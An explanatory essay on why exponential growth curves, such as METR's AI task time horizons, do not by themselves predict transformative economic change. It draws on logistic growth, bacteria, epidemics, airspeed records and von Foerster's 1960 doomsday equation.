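# Exponential growth claims about AI and why growth curves alone do not predict transformative effects

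## The argument from a growth curve to a transformed world

Exponential growth claims about artificial intelligence (AI) are forecasts of large economic or social change based on a steep growth curve, usually of computing power, company revenue or the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) contrasts the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 2 percent to the gross domestic product (GDP) of the United States over ten years, with forecasters who find it plausible that world output will grow by more than 30 percent a year. Much of the disagreement is about the steps that would lead from the curve to the predicted change.

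Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher at Anthropic, argued for trusting the curves in a September 2025 blog post, "Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again". He recalled that in early 2020 anyone who extended the curve of Covid cases could see a pandemic coming, while politicians and commentators still treated it as a remote possibility. He thinks people who doubt AI are repeating the mistake by looking at the errors of today's systems and ignoring how fast the systems improve. He extended two trends in AI capability and concluded that 2026 would be a pivotal year for integrating AI into the economy.

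He draws a conclusion about the economy from trends in task performance. The commentator Richard Hanania separates the prediction that AI will get much better very fast from the prediction that it will transform the world. He thinks the people who made the first prediction have clearly been right so far, so he finds the lack of disruption "even more puzzling" and asks where the growth and job losses are.

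### Doubling times and the time to a level

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by a constant percentage per unit of time. If x0 is its size today and g is its growth rate, its size after a time t is

x(t) = x0 · e^(gt)

Setting x(t) equal to 2·x0 and solving for t gives the doubling time, ln 2 / g, or about 0.69 / g. The doubling time is constant, so the quantity takes as long to grow from 1 to 2 as from 1,000 to 2,000. Kucharski's *Exponentially counterintuitive* gives the "rule of 72" for mental arithmetic, which says that a quantity growing at r percent per week doubles in roughly 72/r weeks, and adds that ten doublings multiply a quantity by about 1,000.

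Taking logarithms turns the formula into ln x(t) = ln x0 + gt, which is a straight line with slope g. Exponential growth therefore looks straight on a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, where equal steps upwards multiply the quantity by the same factor. The best-known AI chart of this kind comes from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. It plots the length of the software tasks that models complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take people. As *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) explains, a straight line on this chart means a fixed doubling time, which METR put at about 7 months, or as little as 3 months for the most recent models alone. A straight line is also easy to extend by eye, and the psychological study *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* starts from the hypothesis that logarithmic charts help people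 anticipate growth for this reason. But the line can be extended just as easily past the last data point, where the chart contains no evidence.

To find when the quantity will reach some level L, set x(t) equal to L and solve for t again:

time to reach L = ln(L / x0) / g

Suppose an AI system can handle tasks of 2.5 hours, and a forecaster wants to know when it will handle tasks of 40 hours, a working week. That is a 16-fold increase, or four doublings. It would take 28 months if the doubling time is 7 months, or a year if it is 3 months.

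The logarithm in this formula explains much of people's confidence in growth curves. If the threshold that matters is really 400 hours, ten times the forecaster's figure, the wait grows by only 3.3 doublings, or 23 months at the slower pace. So while the growth lasts, disagreements about how capable AI must become change the forecast date little. An error in g matters more, because halving the growth rate doubles the whole wait. The formula also assumes that g stays constant.

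People judge exponential growth poorly by intuition. *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) describes a pervasive tendency to treat exponential functions as linear, and reports that households with more of this bias borrow more and save less. Participants in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, who had to recall the case counts for five days in March 2020, underestimated the growth by 45.7 percent on average. These findings support the part of Schrittwieser's comparison that says people misjudge where a given growth rate leads. They don't show how fast AI will grow, which is the point in dispute, because the cases in that experiment had already occurred.

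### A high rate, a large amount, a large effect

Something can grow quickly and still be small. If a firm starts with $1 million in annual revenue and doubles it every year, after ten years it takes in about $1 billion. That is still only roughly a thousandth of one percent of a world economy that produces more than $100 trillion a year. The firm would matter a great deal if its revenue kept doubling for another ten years, but the first decade of growth is only evidence that this might happen.

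Size, in turn, is a poor guide to effect. In The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, Arjun Ramani and Zhengdong Wang imagine an economy that produces only think-pieces and buildings. AI makes writing a hundred times faster but doesn't speed up construction. Because think-pieces can't substitute for buildings, the economy may only double. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, are a small part of world output but changed how great powers deal with each other.

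### What counts as transformative

The phrase "transformative AI" owes much of its currency to Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, who used it for AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. A transformative effect, in the same spirit, is a change in the whole economy or society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. That fixes the order of magnitude and leaves open what would settle a bet, so forecasters have added numbers:

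- Ajeya Cotra, whose definition appears in Open Philanthropy's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, asks for growth in gross world product (the combined output of all countries) of about 20 to 30 percent a year, roughly ten times the present rate.
- Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), ask for a year in which gross world product exceeds 130 percent of its highest earlier value. Measuring from the earlier peak keeps a rebound after a crash from counting. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by such growth before 2100 at about even.
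- Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025), in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, set a lower bar. As Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports it, productivity growth must reach at least three to five times its historical average.
- *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), an expert survey, leaves growth out and asks whether AI replaces humans in at least half of economically useful work.

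These thresholds are far apart. An economy growing 3 percent a year doubles in about 23 years. At 5 percent, a milestone that two researchers debate in Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, it doubles in 14 years, and at 30 percent in a little over two and a half. Two forecasters can agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about whether it will be "transformative" because one means 5 percent growth and the other means 30. A forecast that doesn't specify a threshold is hard to disprove or learn from.

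A growth threshold also ignores changes that stay inside one field. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) argue in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* that all transformative change is practically irreversible, meaning that no motivated group could undo it with the will, knowledge and resources it has. They distinguish several levels of such change. Nuclear weapons irreversibly changed one domain, war and international relations, without spreading through the economy. Electricity spread through nearly every sector and altered daily life. The agricultural and industrial revolutions changed the nature of civilisation, and the industrial revolution coincided with a visible break in long-run measures of health, wealth and energy use.

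So a forecaster who predicts that AI will remake programming or warfare may be right about something very important even if world output keeps growing at its usual pace. Evidence for the narrow claim doesn't by itself support the broad one. Most public arguments from growth curves are about the broad claim, or at least use its vocabulary.

### The inference in four premises

With the terms fixed, the argument from a curve to a transformed world needs four premises.

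1. Measurement: the plotted quantity grows exponentially and tracks something that matters.
2. Persistence: the growth will continue long enough to reach the level in question.
3. Output: the measured gain raises total output, or changes other outcomes, by a similar amount.
4. Adoption: people and organisations will put the capability to use within the forecast period.

Conclusion: AI will have a transformative effect within the forecast period.

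The time-to-level formula applies only to the second premise. It also needs an input from the third: the level on the chart that corresponds to a transformed economy. A forecaster can at least compare revenue with GDP, but there is no agreed way to convert task length into economic terms. A forecaster who picks "one month of work" as the critical level is making an economic assumption that cannot be derived from the chart.

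Each premise can fail while the other three hold. The measurement premise fails if a curve of software tasks, though accurate and durable, is a poor guide to nursing or construction. Growth can also slow before it reaches the level that matters. In Ramani and Wang's example of writers and builders, only the output premise fails: the speed-up is real and everybody uses it, but total output rises only modestly. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* summarises a chapter by the economist Ben Jones that makes a related point about research. Even unlimited AI intelligence would have to wait for physical experiments and regulatory approval, so in his analysis AI that covers many tasks matters more than AI that is superhuman at a few. On adoption, the essay in The Gradient mentions London Underground drivers, who earn close to twice the national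 median although technology that could replace them wholly or partly has existed for decades.

The size of AI's economic effect depends heavily on the later premises. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, models the US economy up to 2030 with separate inputs for the share of tasks that AI affects, the spread of its use across those tasks and the productivity gain per task. With modest values, GDP in 2030 is 1.6 percent higher than it would be without AI. With a middle set of values, it is 8.3 percent higher. In the extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, GDP is 32 percent higher, and growth reaches 15 percent a year. The largest GDP gain is twenty times the smallest, although both come from the same model of the same economy. The paper assigns no probabilities to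 the scenarios. It also leaves out rapid progress in robotics and some of the feedback between AI and research, so the effects could be larger than in the extreme scenario.

The same paper is relevant to Hanania's puzzle. Measured use of AI has grown rapidly, while its effects on the labour market have stayed fairly muted. Korinek and colleagues think this could mean either that the modest scenario is correct or that the economy is at the very start of a more extreme one. In their model, the scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027. If that is roughly right, the absence of large changes in the 2026 economic statistics is weak evidence for either side.

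Both camps tend to miss that when a premise fails, the conclusion may still be true for some other reason. If the task-length curve goes flat next year, the persistence premise is false, and a forecast that relied on it has lost its basis. Firms might still spend the following decade reorganising around existing systems, with very large results. Or a benchmark might turn out to be badly designed, which would undermine the measurement premise, while the real ability of AI systems grows faster than the benchmark showed. A critic who refutes a premise has removed one reason to expect transformation, but needs separate reasons to predict that it won't happen.

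Rough probabilities illustrate the same point. A forecaster who gives each of the four premises an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gets 0.8 to the fourth power, or about 41 percent, for all four together. The total probability of a transformed world is at least that high, because the world could be transformed in other ways. The premises are also not independent. A system that can do a whole job without supervision would probably be easier to adopt than one that needs checking at every step, so evidence of greater capability should raise the estimate for adoption too.

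### The opposite inference

The sceptical counterpart is that all exponentials flatten, so nothing much will happen. The premise has a good record. Axios' *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve* states that "every exponential curve eventually flattens" and cites Moore's Law, the long exponential improvement of computer chips, which ran into physical limits. But it doesn't conclude that nothing much will happen. It leaves open how many doublings AI will go through first, and the whole dispute depends on that number.

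A sceptic who says that the curve will eventually flatten has not said when. In the example of the working week, the curve needed 28 months to reach its target, so a limit that takes hold in the sixth year would not affect that forecast. To conclude that AI will change little, the sceptic also has to claim that growth will slow before AI reaches the level that matters, that AI will have only small effects at whatever level it does reach, and that wider use afterwards won't change this. These claims reverse the earlier ones about persistence, output and adoption, and each needs its own evidence. Moore's Law is also a weak example for the sceptic, because it hit limits only after it had driven the rise of the personal computer.

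Sceptics have a better argument than that the curves will flatten. Ramani and Wang, writing in The Gradient, point out that in the world's leading economies the trend growth rate of GDP per person has never exceeded 3 percent a year, even with steam, electricity, computers and the internet. Those technologies also improved remarkably fast, with little effect on overall growth, so Ramani and Wang think only strong evidence should make anyone expect something hugely different from AI. Their argument challenges the premise about output directly, without predicting when any curve will bend, and puts the burden of proof on anyone who predicts growth of 20 or 30 percent. They partly concede its weakness when they note that growth was once close to zero. An observer in 1700 who reasoned from the record in the same way would have thought the Industrial Revolution very unlikely.

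## Exponential, S-shaped and faster-than-exponential growth in nature and economics

The observer of 1700 would have been wrong because the growth rate changed. Incomes that had hardly moved for centuries began to rise by a percent or two a year. Whether a steep curve will continue depends on how its percentage growth rate changes as the quantity grows. If the rate stays the same, growth is exponential. If it falls towards zero as the quantity nears a ceiling K, growth is logistic, or S-shaped. If it rises with the quantity, growth is hyperbolic, which is faster than exponential.

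| Growth | Percentage growth rate at size x | Doubling time | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | r | constant | no ceiling, but finite at every date |
| Logistic | r(1 − x/K) | lengthens | levels off at K |
| Hyperbolic | a·x | halves with every doubling | infinite at a finite date |

On a logarithmic chart, exponential growth is a straight line, logistic growth bends downwards and hyperbolic growth bends upwards. Over a short period, all three can look straight.

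### A constant rate: populations and incomes

Exponential growth arises when each unit of a quantity adds new units at a rate that doesn't depend on how many there already are. A population of N people with B births and D deaths per person each year grows by (B − D)·N a year, so its percentage growth rate is B − D, whether N is a thousand or a billion. Reproduction drives this growth, which stays exponential as long as births and deaths per person don't change. That requires enough food and space for every newcomer.

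The English economist Thomas Malthus warned at the end of the 18th century that population could grow exponentially while farm output grew only by a fixed amount each period. By his reckoning, according to the magazine Nautilus, Great Britain would have 112 million people after a century, 16 times as many as at the start, and less than half the food they needed. By 1900 it had 35 million people, five times as many as at the start, and most of them ate well. A 16-fold rise over a century is about 2.8 percent a year and a fivefold rise is about 1.6 percent, a difference that compounds to a factor of about three.

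The history blog ACOUP, in *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)*, traces part of Malthus's mistake to the period he lived in. He took his growth rate from the start of the demographic transition, the shift from high birth and death rates to low ones, when population grows quickly because death rates fall before birth rates. He then treated that unusual rate as permanent. He did allow for checks on growth, such as later marriage, famine and disease, but Britain's growth fell short of his figure without the mass hunger he feared.

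Some exponentials last much longer. Charles Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that US growth has been stable at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years. At that rate, income per person doubles every 35 years and rises about twentyfold over the whole period (1.02^150 ≈ 19.5). Yet a household on $60,000 gains only $1,200 in a year, and a promotion or an illness changes its budget far more. People living through this growth think of it as normal life. The same formula describes the growth in AI task lengths, but METR found that those double every 7 months, a doubling time one-sixtieth as long.

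Growth can compound because a society reinvests part of each year's output in machines, schooling and research, which raise output in later years, and a richer society has more to reinvest. This does not explain why the rate has stayed so close to 2 percent. American incomes have kept growing exponentially since 1950, which makes them an awkward case for anyone who relies on the slogan that all exponentials flatten.

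### A falling rate: bacteria and epidemics

Malthus's formula has no ceiling. The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst supplied one in the 19th century by adding limited resources, as Physics of Risk's *End of the world in 2026?* explains in its comparison of population models. The result is the logistic equation, in which the quantity grows per unit of time by

dx/dt = r · x · (1 − x/K)

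The percentage growth rate is therefore r(1 − x/K). While x is far below the ceiling K, the bracket is almost 1 and growth is nearly exponential at rate r. At a tenth of the ceiling, the growth rate has dropped by only a tenth. A quantity that started growing at 40 percent a year would still be growing at 36 percent, and year-to-year noise could easily hide the difference. At half the ceiling, the growth rate is half of r. This is the inflection point, where the quantity adds the most per unit of time, after which the additions shrink.

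A logistic curve takes about 3.2 of its original doubling times to grow from a tenth of its ceiling to its inflection point, where growth is fastest. So a curve can look almost perfectly exponential when it is only about three doubling times from that point, and it can look the same when its ceiling is a thousand times higher.

In *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, Christoph Hartmann (2023) gives the textbook example of bacteria, which grow exponentially until they reach the side of the dish. Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that a dish starts with 1,000 bacteria, each cell divides every half hour, and the dish can support a billion.

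| Hours | Bacteria with no ceiling | Bacteria with a ceiling of 1 billion | Growth rate, as a share of r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% |
| 5 | 1.02 million | 1.02 million | 99.9% |
| 8 | 66 million | 62 million | 94% |
| 9 | 262 million | 208 million | 79% |
| 10 | 1.05 billion | 512 million | 49% |
| 11 | 4.2 billion | 807 million | 19% |
| 12 | 16.8 billion | 944 million | 6% |

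The ceiling makes a difference of at most 6 percent during the first eight hours, but four hours later the formula without a ceiling is too high by a factor of nearly 18. By then there is less food per cell, though cells still divide by the same process. Someone who had weighed the food at the start could have worked out roughly when the growth would stop.

A population in a real dish can fare worse than the one in the table. The logistic formula describes a ceiling at which a population can stay, for instance because fresh food keeps arriving. If nobody replaces the food, the cells use it up and die. Hartmann also says that growth levels off with luck and that the population otherwise collapses. He uses the dish as a model for AI, whose limits he expects at around the level of human knowledge, give or take an order of magnitude. The analogy is much better support for the existence of a ceiling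 than for its being near that level. A biologist can measure the food in a dish, but Hartmann bases his estimate on qualitative arguments about data, experiments and the unpredictability of the world.

An epidemic slows down because the infection runs out of people to infect. In a hypothetical town of 100,000, ten people catch a new disease. Each sick person infects two others as long as nobody is immune, and everyone who recovers stays immune. Ten cases lead to 20, then 40, then 80. In the sixth round about 630 people fall ill, close to the 640 that doubling would give. But once half the town has had the disease, half of the people each sick person would have infected are immune. Each case then leads to only one more on average, and new cases stop rising. They peak in the twelfth round at about 15,000, instead of the 41,000 that doubling would have produced.

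Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a blog post on S-curves and AI, also uses total cases in an epidemic as its classic example, and describes the curve as flattening when everyone has been infected. In the standard model it flattens sooner, because infected people eventually meet too few susceptible people to keep the outbreak going. The outbreak in the imaginary town ends with about 80,000 people infected.

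The ceiling depends on people's behavior as well as on the disease. If the townspeople halve their contacts at the start, each case infects only one other person and the outbreak never takes off. The Covid curves that Schrittwieser recalled bent in many countries in the spring of 2020 because people stayed at home, long before most of them had caught the virus. He was right that the early curve was a warning, but how far it would rise depended partly on how people reacted.

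### Airspeed: a chain of S-curves

Technologies often follow an S-curve as well, because engineers find the large improvements early and then approach a physical limit. But a chart of a whole field usually covers several technologies. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of the airspeed record, which, as the author understands it, combines three or four generations of engines, including propellers and turbojets. Engineers improved each generation until it neared its limits, and then a better one replaced it.

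A chain like this can look exponential even though none of its links does for long. Suppose that each new type of engine triples the top speed and that a successor arrives every 20 years. The record then doubles about every 12 or 13 years as long as successors keep arriving. In the last years of the propeller, an engineer could have correctly shown that propellers were near their limit, but would have been wrong to conclude that airspeed was too. Anyone who extrapolated the record speeds, however, was assuming the arrival of an engine that didn't exist yet.

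That bet eventually failed. According to Astral Codex Ten, the last generation of engines, ramjets (which use the aircraft's own forward speed to compress the incoming air), reached its limit at about 3,500 km/h, and there was no economic or regulatory will to develop anything faster. An engineer could have estimated that limit from the ramjet's design, but predicting that the record would stop there also required knowing whether governments or companies would pay for a faster type of engine.

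### A rising rate: hyperbolic growth

Hyperbolic growth needs a feedback that goes beyond reproduction: a larger quantity must make each unit more productive. In the simplest version the percentage growth rate is proportional to the quantity, so that

dx/dt = a · x²

Starting from x0, the solution is x(t) = x0 / (1 − a·x0·t), and the denominator reaches zero at t = 1/(a·x0). A quantity that starts out growing at 1 percent a year doubles after 50 years. Because its growth rate has also doubled by then, the next doubling takes 25 years, and the one after that takes 12.5. Infinitely many doublings fit into 100 years. At a constant 1 percent, the same quantity would be 2.7 times its original size after a century.

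One source of such feedback is cooperation. The number of possible pairs in a group grows roughly with the square of its size, which explains the square in the equation if new members or new ideas come from encounters between people. Richard Fowler (1983), in *Binary Population Growth Processes*, reported that estimates of world population fit an equation of this kind. AI systems that help build better AI systems might be another source of such feedback.

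No population or economy can become infinite, so a hyperbolic formula must fail before the date at which it reaches infinity, however well it fits the past. It is unclear how long before that date it will fail.

### The doomsday equation

On 4 November 1960 the journal *Science* published an article with the title "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". Its authors were Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-American professor at the University of Illinois who worked on cybernetics (the study of feedback and control), and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. They began with the logistic equation and conceded that it fits fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes reasonably well. Such creatures can't communicate, so they mostly compete, and crowding hurts them. People, however, form coalitions. The three authors suggested treating humanity as a single player in a game against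 nature, a player that becomes more capable as it grows. They therefore let the growth rate per head rise with the population N, in proportion to N^(1/k), where k is a number to be found from the data. The solution is

N(t) = C / (t0 − t)^k

where t0 is the date at which N becomes infinite. They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, and the best fit gave k = 0.99, C = 179 billion and t0 = 2026.87, or mid-November 2026. Since k is so close to 1, anyone can do the sum approximately in their head by dividing 179 billion by the number of years left. On this curve the percentage growth rate is 0.99 divided by the years left, which was about 1.5 percent in 1960, and the population doubles in about half the time remaining.

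The curve fit the estimates well, with an average deviation (root mean square) of about 7 percent over two thousand years that included several technological revolutions. According to the paper, Charlemagne, with the evidence he could have had, would have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Extended backwards, the formula put the first human being about 200 billion years ago, several times the age of the universe as astronomers then estimated it. The paper notes that the assumption about communication loses its meaning that far back, but it doesn't apply the same caution to the future end of the curve.

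They may not have meant the date seriously. Their estimate of t0 had a margin of error of five and a half years either way, so it could not single out a Friday the 13th. Asharq Al-Awsat's *عندما أخطأ العلماء في موعد نهاية العالم* (2026) notes that the date would have been von Foerster's 115th birthday. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that he did not really expect an infinite population and used the equation to attract attention. He and his students wanted people to halve the birth rate, to slightly more than two children per family, through a control mechanism they called a "peoplo-stat".

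The Asharq Al-Awsat article also quotes a criticism by Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, that the form of the equation made the infinite result inevitable. He is right, because every formula of this form with a positive k reaches infinity at some date. The population data could affect only the date, and they didn't determine it very precisely. Physics of Risk finds that a curve with k = 1.17 and doomsday around 2100 also fits reasonably well.

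### How population left the curve

For three decades the forecast was more accurate than its critics. The table below compares the equation's results with actual and projected world population. The dates when the population passed whole billions come from Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), the figure for 2000 from a paper by Robert Wyman, and the United Nations projection for July 2026 from Statistics Times' *World population* (2026).

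| Year | Population on the curve | Actual population | Growth rate on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1927 | 1.9 billion | 2 billion | 1.0% |
| 1974 | 3.5 billion | 4 billion | 1.9% |
| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5 billion | 2.5% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion | 3.7% |
| July 2026 | 480 billion | 8.3 billion | 268% |

World population was higher than the doomsday equation predicted in 1974 and 1987. Stuart Umpleby lists his 1987 follow-up article, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", in *Papers on World Population*. Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that population was still ahead of the equation at the halfway point in 1994. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) dates population's fall below the predicted level to around 1993, while Physics of Risk dates it closer to 2000. These differences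 are small and probably come from the population series each source used.

The growth rate had peaked much earlier. Our World in Data puts the peak in 1963, at 2.3 percent a year, while the World Bank series in FRED's *Population Growth for World* gives 2.1 percent for that year. The acceleration that the equation depended on therefore ended within three years of publication. Nobody could see this by comparing the population with the curve, because the population grew faster in the 1960s than the equation required, which was only 1.55 percent in 1963, and so built up a lead. The equation's rate didn't reach 2.1 percent until about 1980. From then on, at the latest, the real population grew more slowly than the curve, but it took more than another decade to use up the lead. As the lead shrank, the forecast looked more accurate, and in 1987 it looked better than ever, 24 years after the growth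 rate had peaked.

The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". As the demographer Dean Spears explains in the same article, sanitation, better nutrition and the germ theory of disease kept more children alive, while families had not started having many more. Such a fall in mortality can happen only once, since a death rate can't drop below zero, and parents tend to have fewer children when most survive. Schooling and paid work for women, contraception and the move to cities lowered birth rates further. The two thousand years of data recorded a growing population and, towards the end, falling mortality, which von Foerster and his students interpreted as evidence of a feedback from population size to cooperation that would keep strengthening.

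World population since the 1960s has roughly followed the upper part of an S-curve, but hunger was not the cause. The food supply kept up, as von Foerster had expected, and births fell in countries that were getting richer and better fed. The evidence therefore doesn't support the suggestion in Physics of Risk that von Foerster's model failed because it left out finite resources, the limit that applies to the bacteria in the dish. A forecaster in 1960 who rejected the hyperbola and calculated a ceiling from the world's farmland would have predicted the right shape for the wrong reason, and might well have put the ceiling in the wrong place.

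On Friday 13 November 2026, the world had about 8.3 billion people, or 8.2 billion by the US Census Bureau's estimate in *World Population Day* (2026). The population is growing by 0.83 percent a year, or roughly 69 million people. The United Nations expects it to peak at around 10.3 billion in the 2080s, according to AP's *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion* (2024). UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026) says that von Foerster wrongly assumed exponential growth, but this understates his claim. Constant growth of 1.5 percent a year from 1960 would have produced fewer than 9 billion people by now, not the infinite number he predicted.

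The "peoplo-stat" more or less came about too. SciTechDaily puts today's birth rate at slightly less than half the 1960 rate, and women now have 2.23 children on average, according to Egyptian statistics agency figures reported in Sada El-Balad's *الإحصاء يعلن وصول سكان مصر لـ 108.6 مليون نسمة* (2026). Some governments used force, notably China with its one-child policy and India with its sterilisation campaigns of the 1970s. Spears thinks birth rates would probably have fallen without it. If he is right, warnings like von Foerster's did little to prevent doomsday, and the decline came mostly from choices parents were making anyway.

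### What a growth curve records

Each of these trends depended on a mechanism and the conditions it worked under, and the trend changed when either of them did. The bacteria ran short of food, and the infection ran short of people to infect. Aircraft builders reached the limit of one engine, and nobody paid for the next. World population growth slowed once most of the possible fall in child deaths had happened. American income is the exception so far, perhaps because people have kept finding new technologies as the old ones matured. The signs of a coming change were in the food supply, the share of the town that was immune, the development budgets, and the birth and death rates. The curves themselves showed very little of this, and the population curve still seemed to be on trend decades after growth had begun to slow.

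People who study the mechanism can still get the conditions wrong. Demographers wrote to *Science* in 1960 to call the doomsday forecast ridiculous, and they were right that its ending was impossible. But their profession had a record of expecting growth to slow too soon. Wyman recalls that leading demographers projected the population of 2000 in the 1940s, and that the world's population grew three and a half times as fast as they had projected. In 1947 the US Census Bureau published a range of forecasts for the American population, and within three years the actual population had exceeded the highest of them. Forecasters of solar power have repeatedly made a similar mistake. UA.News cites the historian Alan MacEachern's judgement that von Foerster's equation was more accurate in the 1970s and 1980s than most demographers' forecasts.

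## What the vertical axis of an AI growth curve measures

AI ability has no agreed unit of measurement. World population does, since it is counted in people, and four billion people is twice as many as two billion. Anyone who plots AI ability has to choose a unit, and the same progress can look exponential, linear or flat depending on the choice.

### What "twice as much" requires

A quantity can be said to have doubled only on a scale where zero means none of it and every unit stands for the same amount. Length, money and time have such scales. Zero on the Celsius scale is only the freezing point of water, so a day at 20°C is not twice as hot as a day at 10°C. On the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero, it is 3.5 percent hotter. School marks are a worse scale for knowledge than Celsius is for temperature, because a pupil with no marks still knows something and the last ten marks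 may take more study than the first fifty.

Linear growth needs only equal units. Exponential growth also needs the true zero, because a percentage is a share of the distance from zero.

Suppose an AI system has a time horizon of 15 minutes, meaning it completes half of the tasks that take a person 15 minutes. Suppose also that this horizon doubles every year and that the system's odds of success on any task equal the horizon divided by the task's length.

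| Year | Time horizon | Index (10 points per doubling) | Success on one-minute tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 100 | 94% |
| 1 | 30 minutes | 110 | 97% |
| 2 | 1 hour | 120 | 98% |
| 3 | 2 hours | 130 | 99% |
| 4 | 4 hours | 140 | 99.6% |

All three columns describe the same system, but the horizon grows exponentially, the index rises in a straight line, and the success rate hardly changes. Even so, the failure rate on one-minute tasks falls exponentially, halving every year from about 6 percent to 0.4 percent. A firm that loses a lot of money on each failure would notice that decline more than the rise in the index.

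In a 2018 article for Princeton CITP, the computer scientist Ed Felten pointed out that computing power had doubled every 18 months for decades while the Elo rating of chess programs rose in a remarkably straight line. Elo is the standard measure of playing strength, and a player rated 100 points above an opponent should win 64 percent of the time. Felten took this as evidence that exponential growth in the inputs to AI may produce only linear growth in what it achieves.

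But Elo is a logarithmic scale. A 64 percent chance means odds of about 1.8 to 1, and every further 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.8, so a gain of 1,000 points multiplies them by more than 300. Chess programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent therefore also grew exponentially. Felten's observation that each doubling of computing power added a similar number of Elo points is still informative, but it can't establish that the progress was slow, because that depends on what someone wants a chess program to do.

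### How METR calculates a time horizon

The best systems soon score close to full marks on most AI tests, and their scores on an old test can't be compared with scores on the harder one that replaces it. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how METR got around this by putting tasks from different tests on one scale, according to how long they take a human expert. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, introduced the resulting measure, the 50 percent time horizon. Two statisticians at UC Berkeley, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the method in enough detail to follow it step by step:

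1. METR collects software tasks, each with a program that scores the result automatically. The suite it used from January 2026, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, such as looking up a fact, writing a function or training a small AI model.
2. Software engineers attempt the tasks while METR times them, typically with about four attempts per task. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the task's length. For 29 percent of the tasks METR has no valid timing and uses an expert's figure.
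3. Each AI system attempts each task around eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. Only success counts, and the time the system takes doesn't matter.
4. METR fits a curve for each system that gives its chance of success on a task of any length.
5. METR reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent and plots it against the system's release date.

*The latest AI scaling graph*, a 2025 article in Gary Marcus's newsletter, describes one of the longer tasks. An engineer has to write code that processes payments from different time zones and currencies without recording any of them twice. Experts took 23 hours and 37 minutes on average.

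The curve in the fourth step is logistic, like the growth curve of bacteria in a dish, but here it describes how success falls as tasks get longer:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t)

In the equation ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t), p is the chance of success and t is the number of minutes the task takes a human. A more able system has a higher α, while β measures how steeply success drops with each doubling of task length. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so log₂(t) = α/β and the horizon is 2^(α/β). With invented values of α = 4.2 and β = 0.6, the horizon is 2^7, or 128 minutes. For an 80 percent chance of success, the left side is ln 4, about 1.39, and the same system's horizon is only about 26 minutes.

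The exponential trend doesn't seem to depend on this formula. *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, calls the trend almost a tautology once one assumes a logistic curve. A METR employee replied by fitting a different curve to the data and still found exponential growth. Another commenter made no assumption about the curve's shape and got a similar result. Nguyen and Fithian, who don't dispute the exponential rise, also note that the fit doesn't use the release dates.

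The METR employee's explanation is that the tasks are spread roughly evenly over a logarithmic scale of length, and the share AI systems solve has risen at a roughly steady rate. Each extra few percent of the suite solved therefore means another doubling of task length. The exponential in the data is real, and it comes from how long the tasks take people.

### The values and their ceiling

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists a horizon of 4 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase in 35 months, or one doubling about every 4.7 months.

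METR's estimates of the doubling time depend on the starting date. The seven-month figure covers the period since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) mentions a possible acceleration to four months in 2024. METR (2026) recalculated the horizons of 14 systems with the larger suite and found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024.

In March 2026 METR corrected its calculations again, in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, and the horizons of recent systems fell by up to 20 percent. A 20 percent fall is only a third of a doubling, or five to six weeks of progress at a doubling time of four months. The rate of growth is generally much more certain than the level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that no variation of the analysis changed the doubling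 time by more than 10 percent. A systematic error in those times as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR could also have misjudged the doubling time if it gave the harder tasks to stronger engineers, but this has not been tested.

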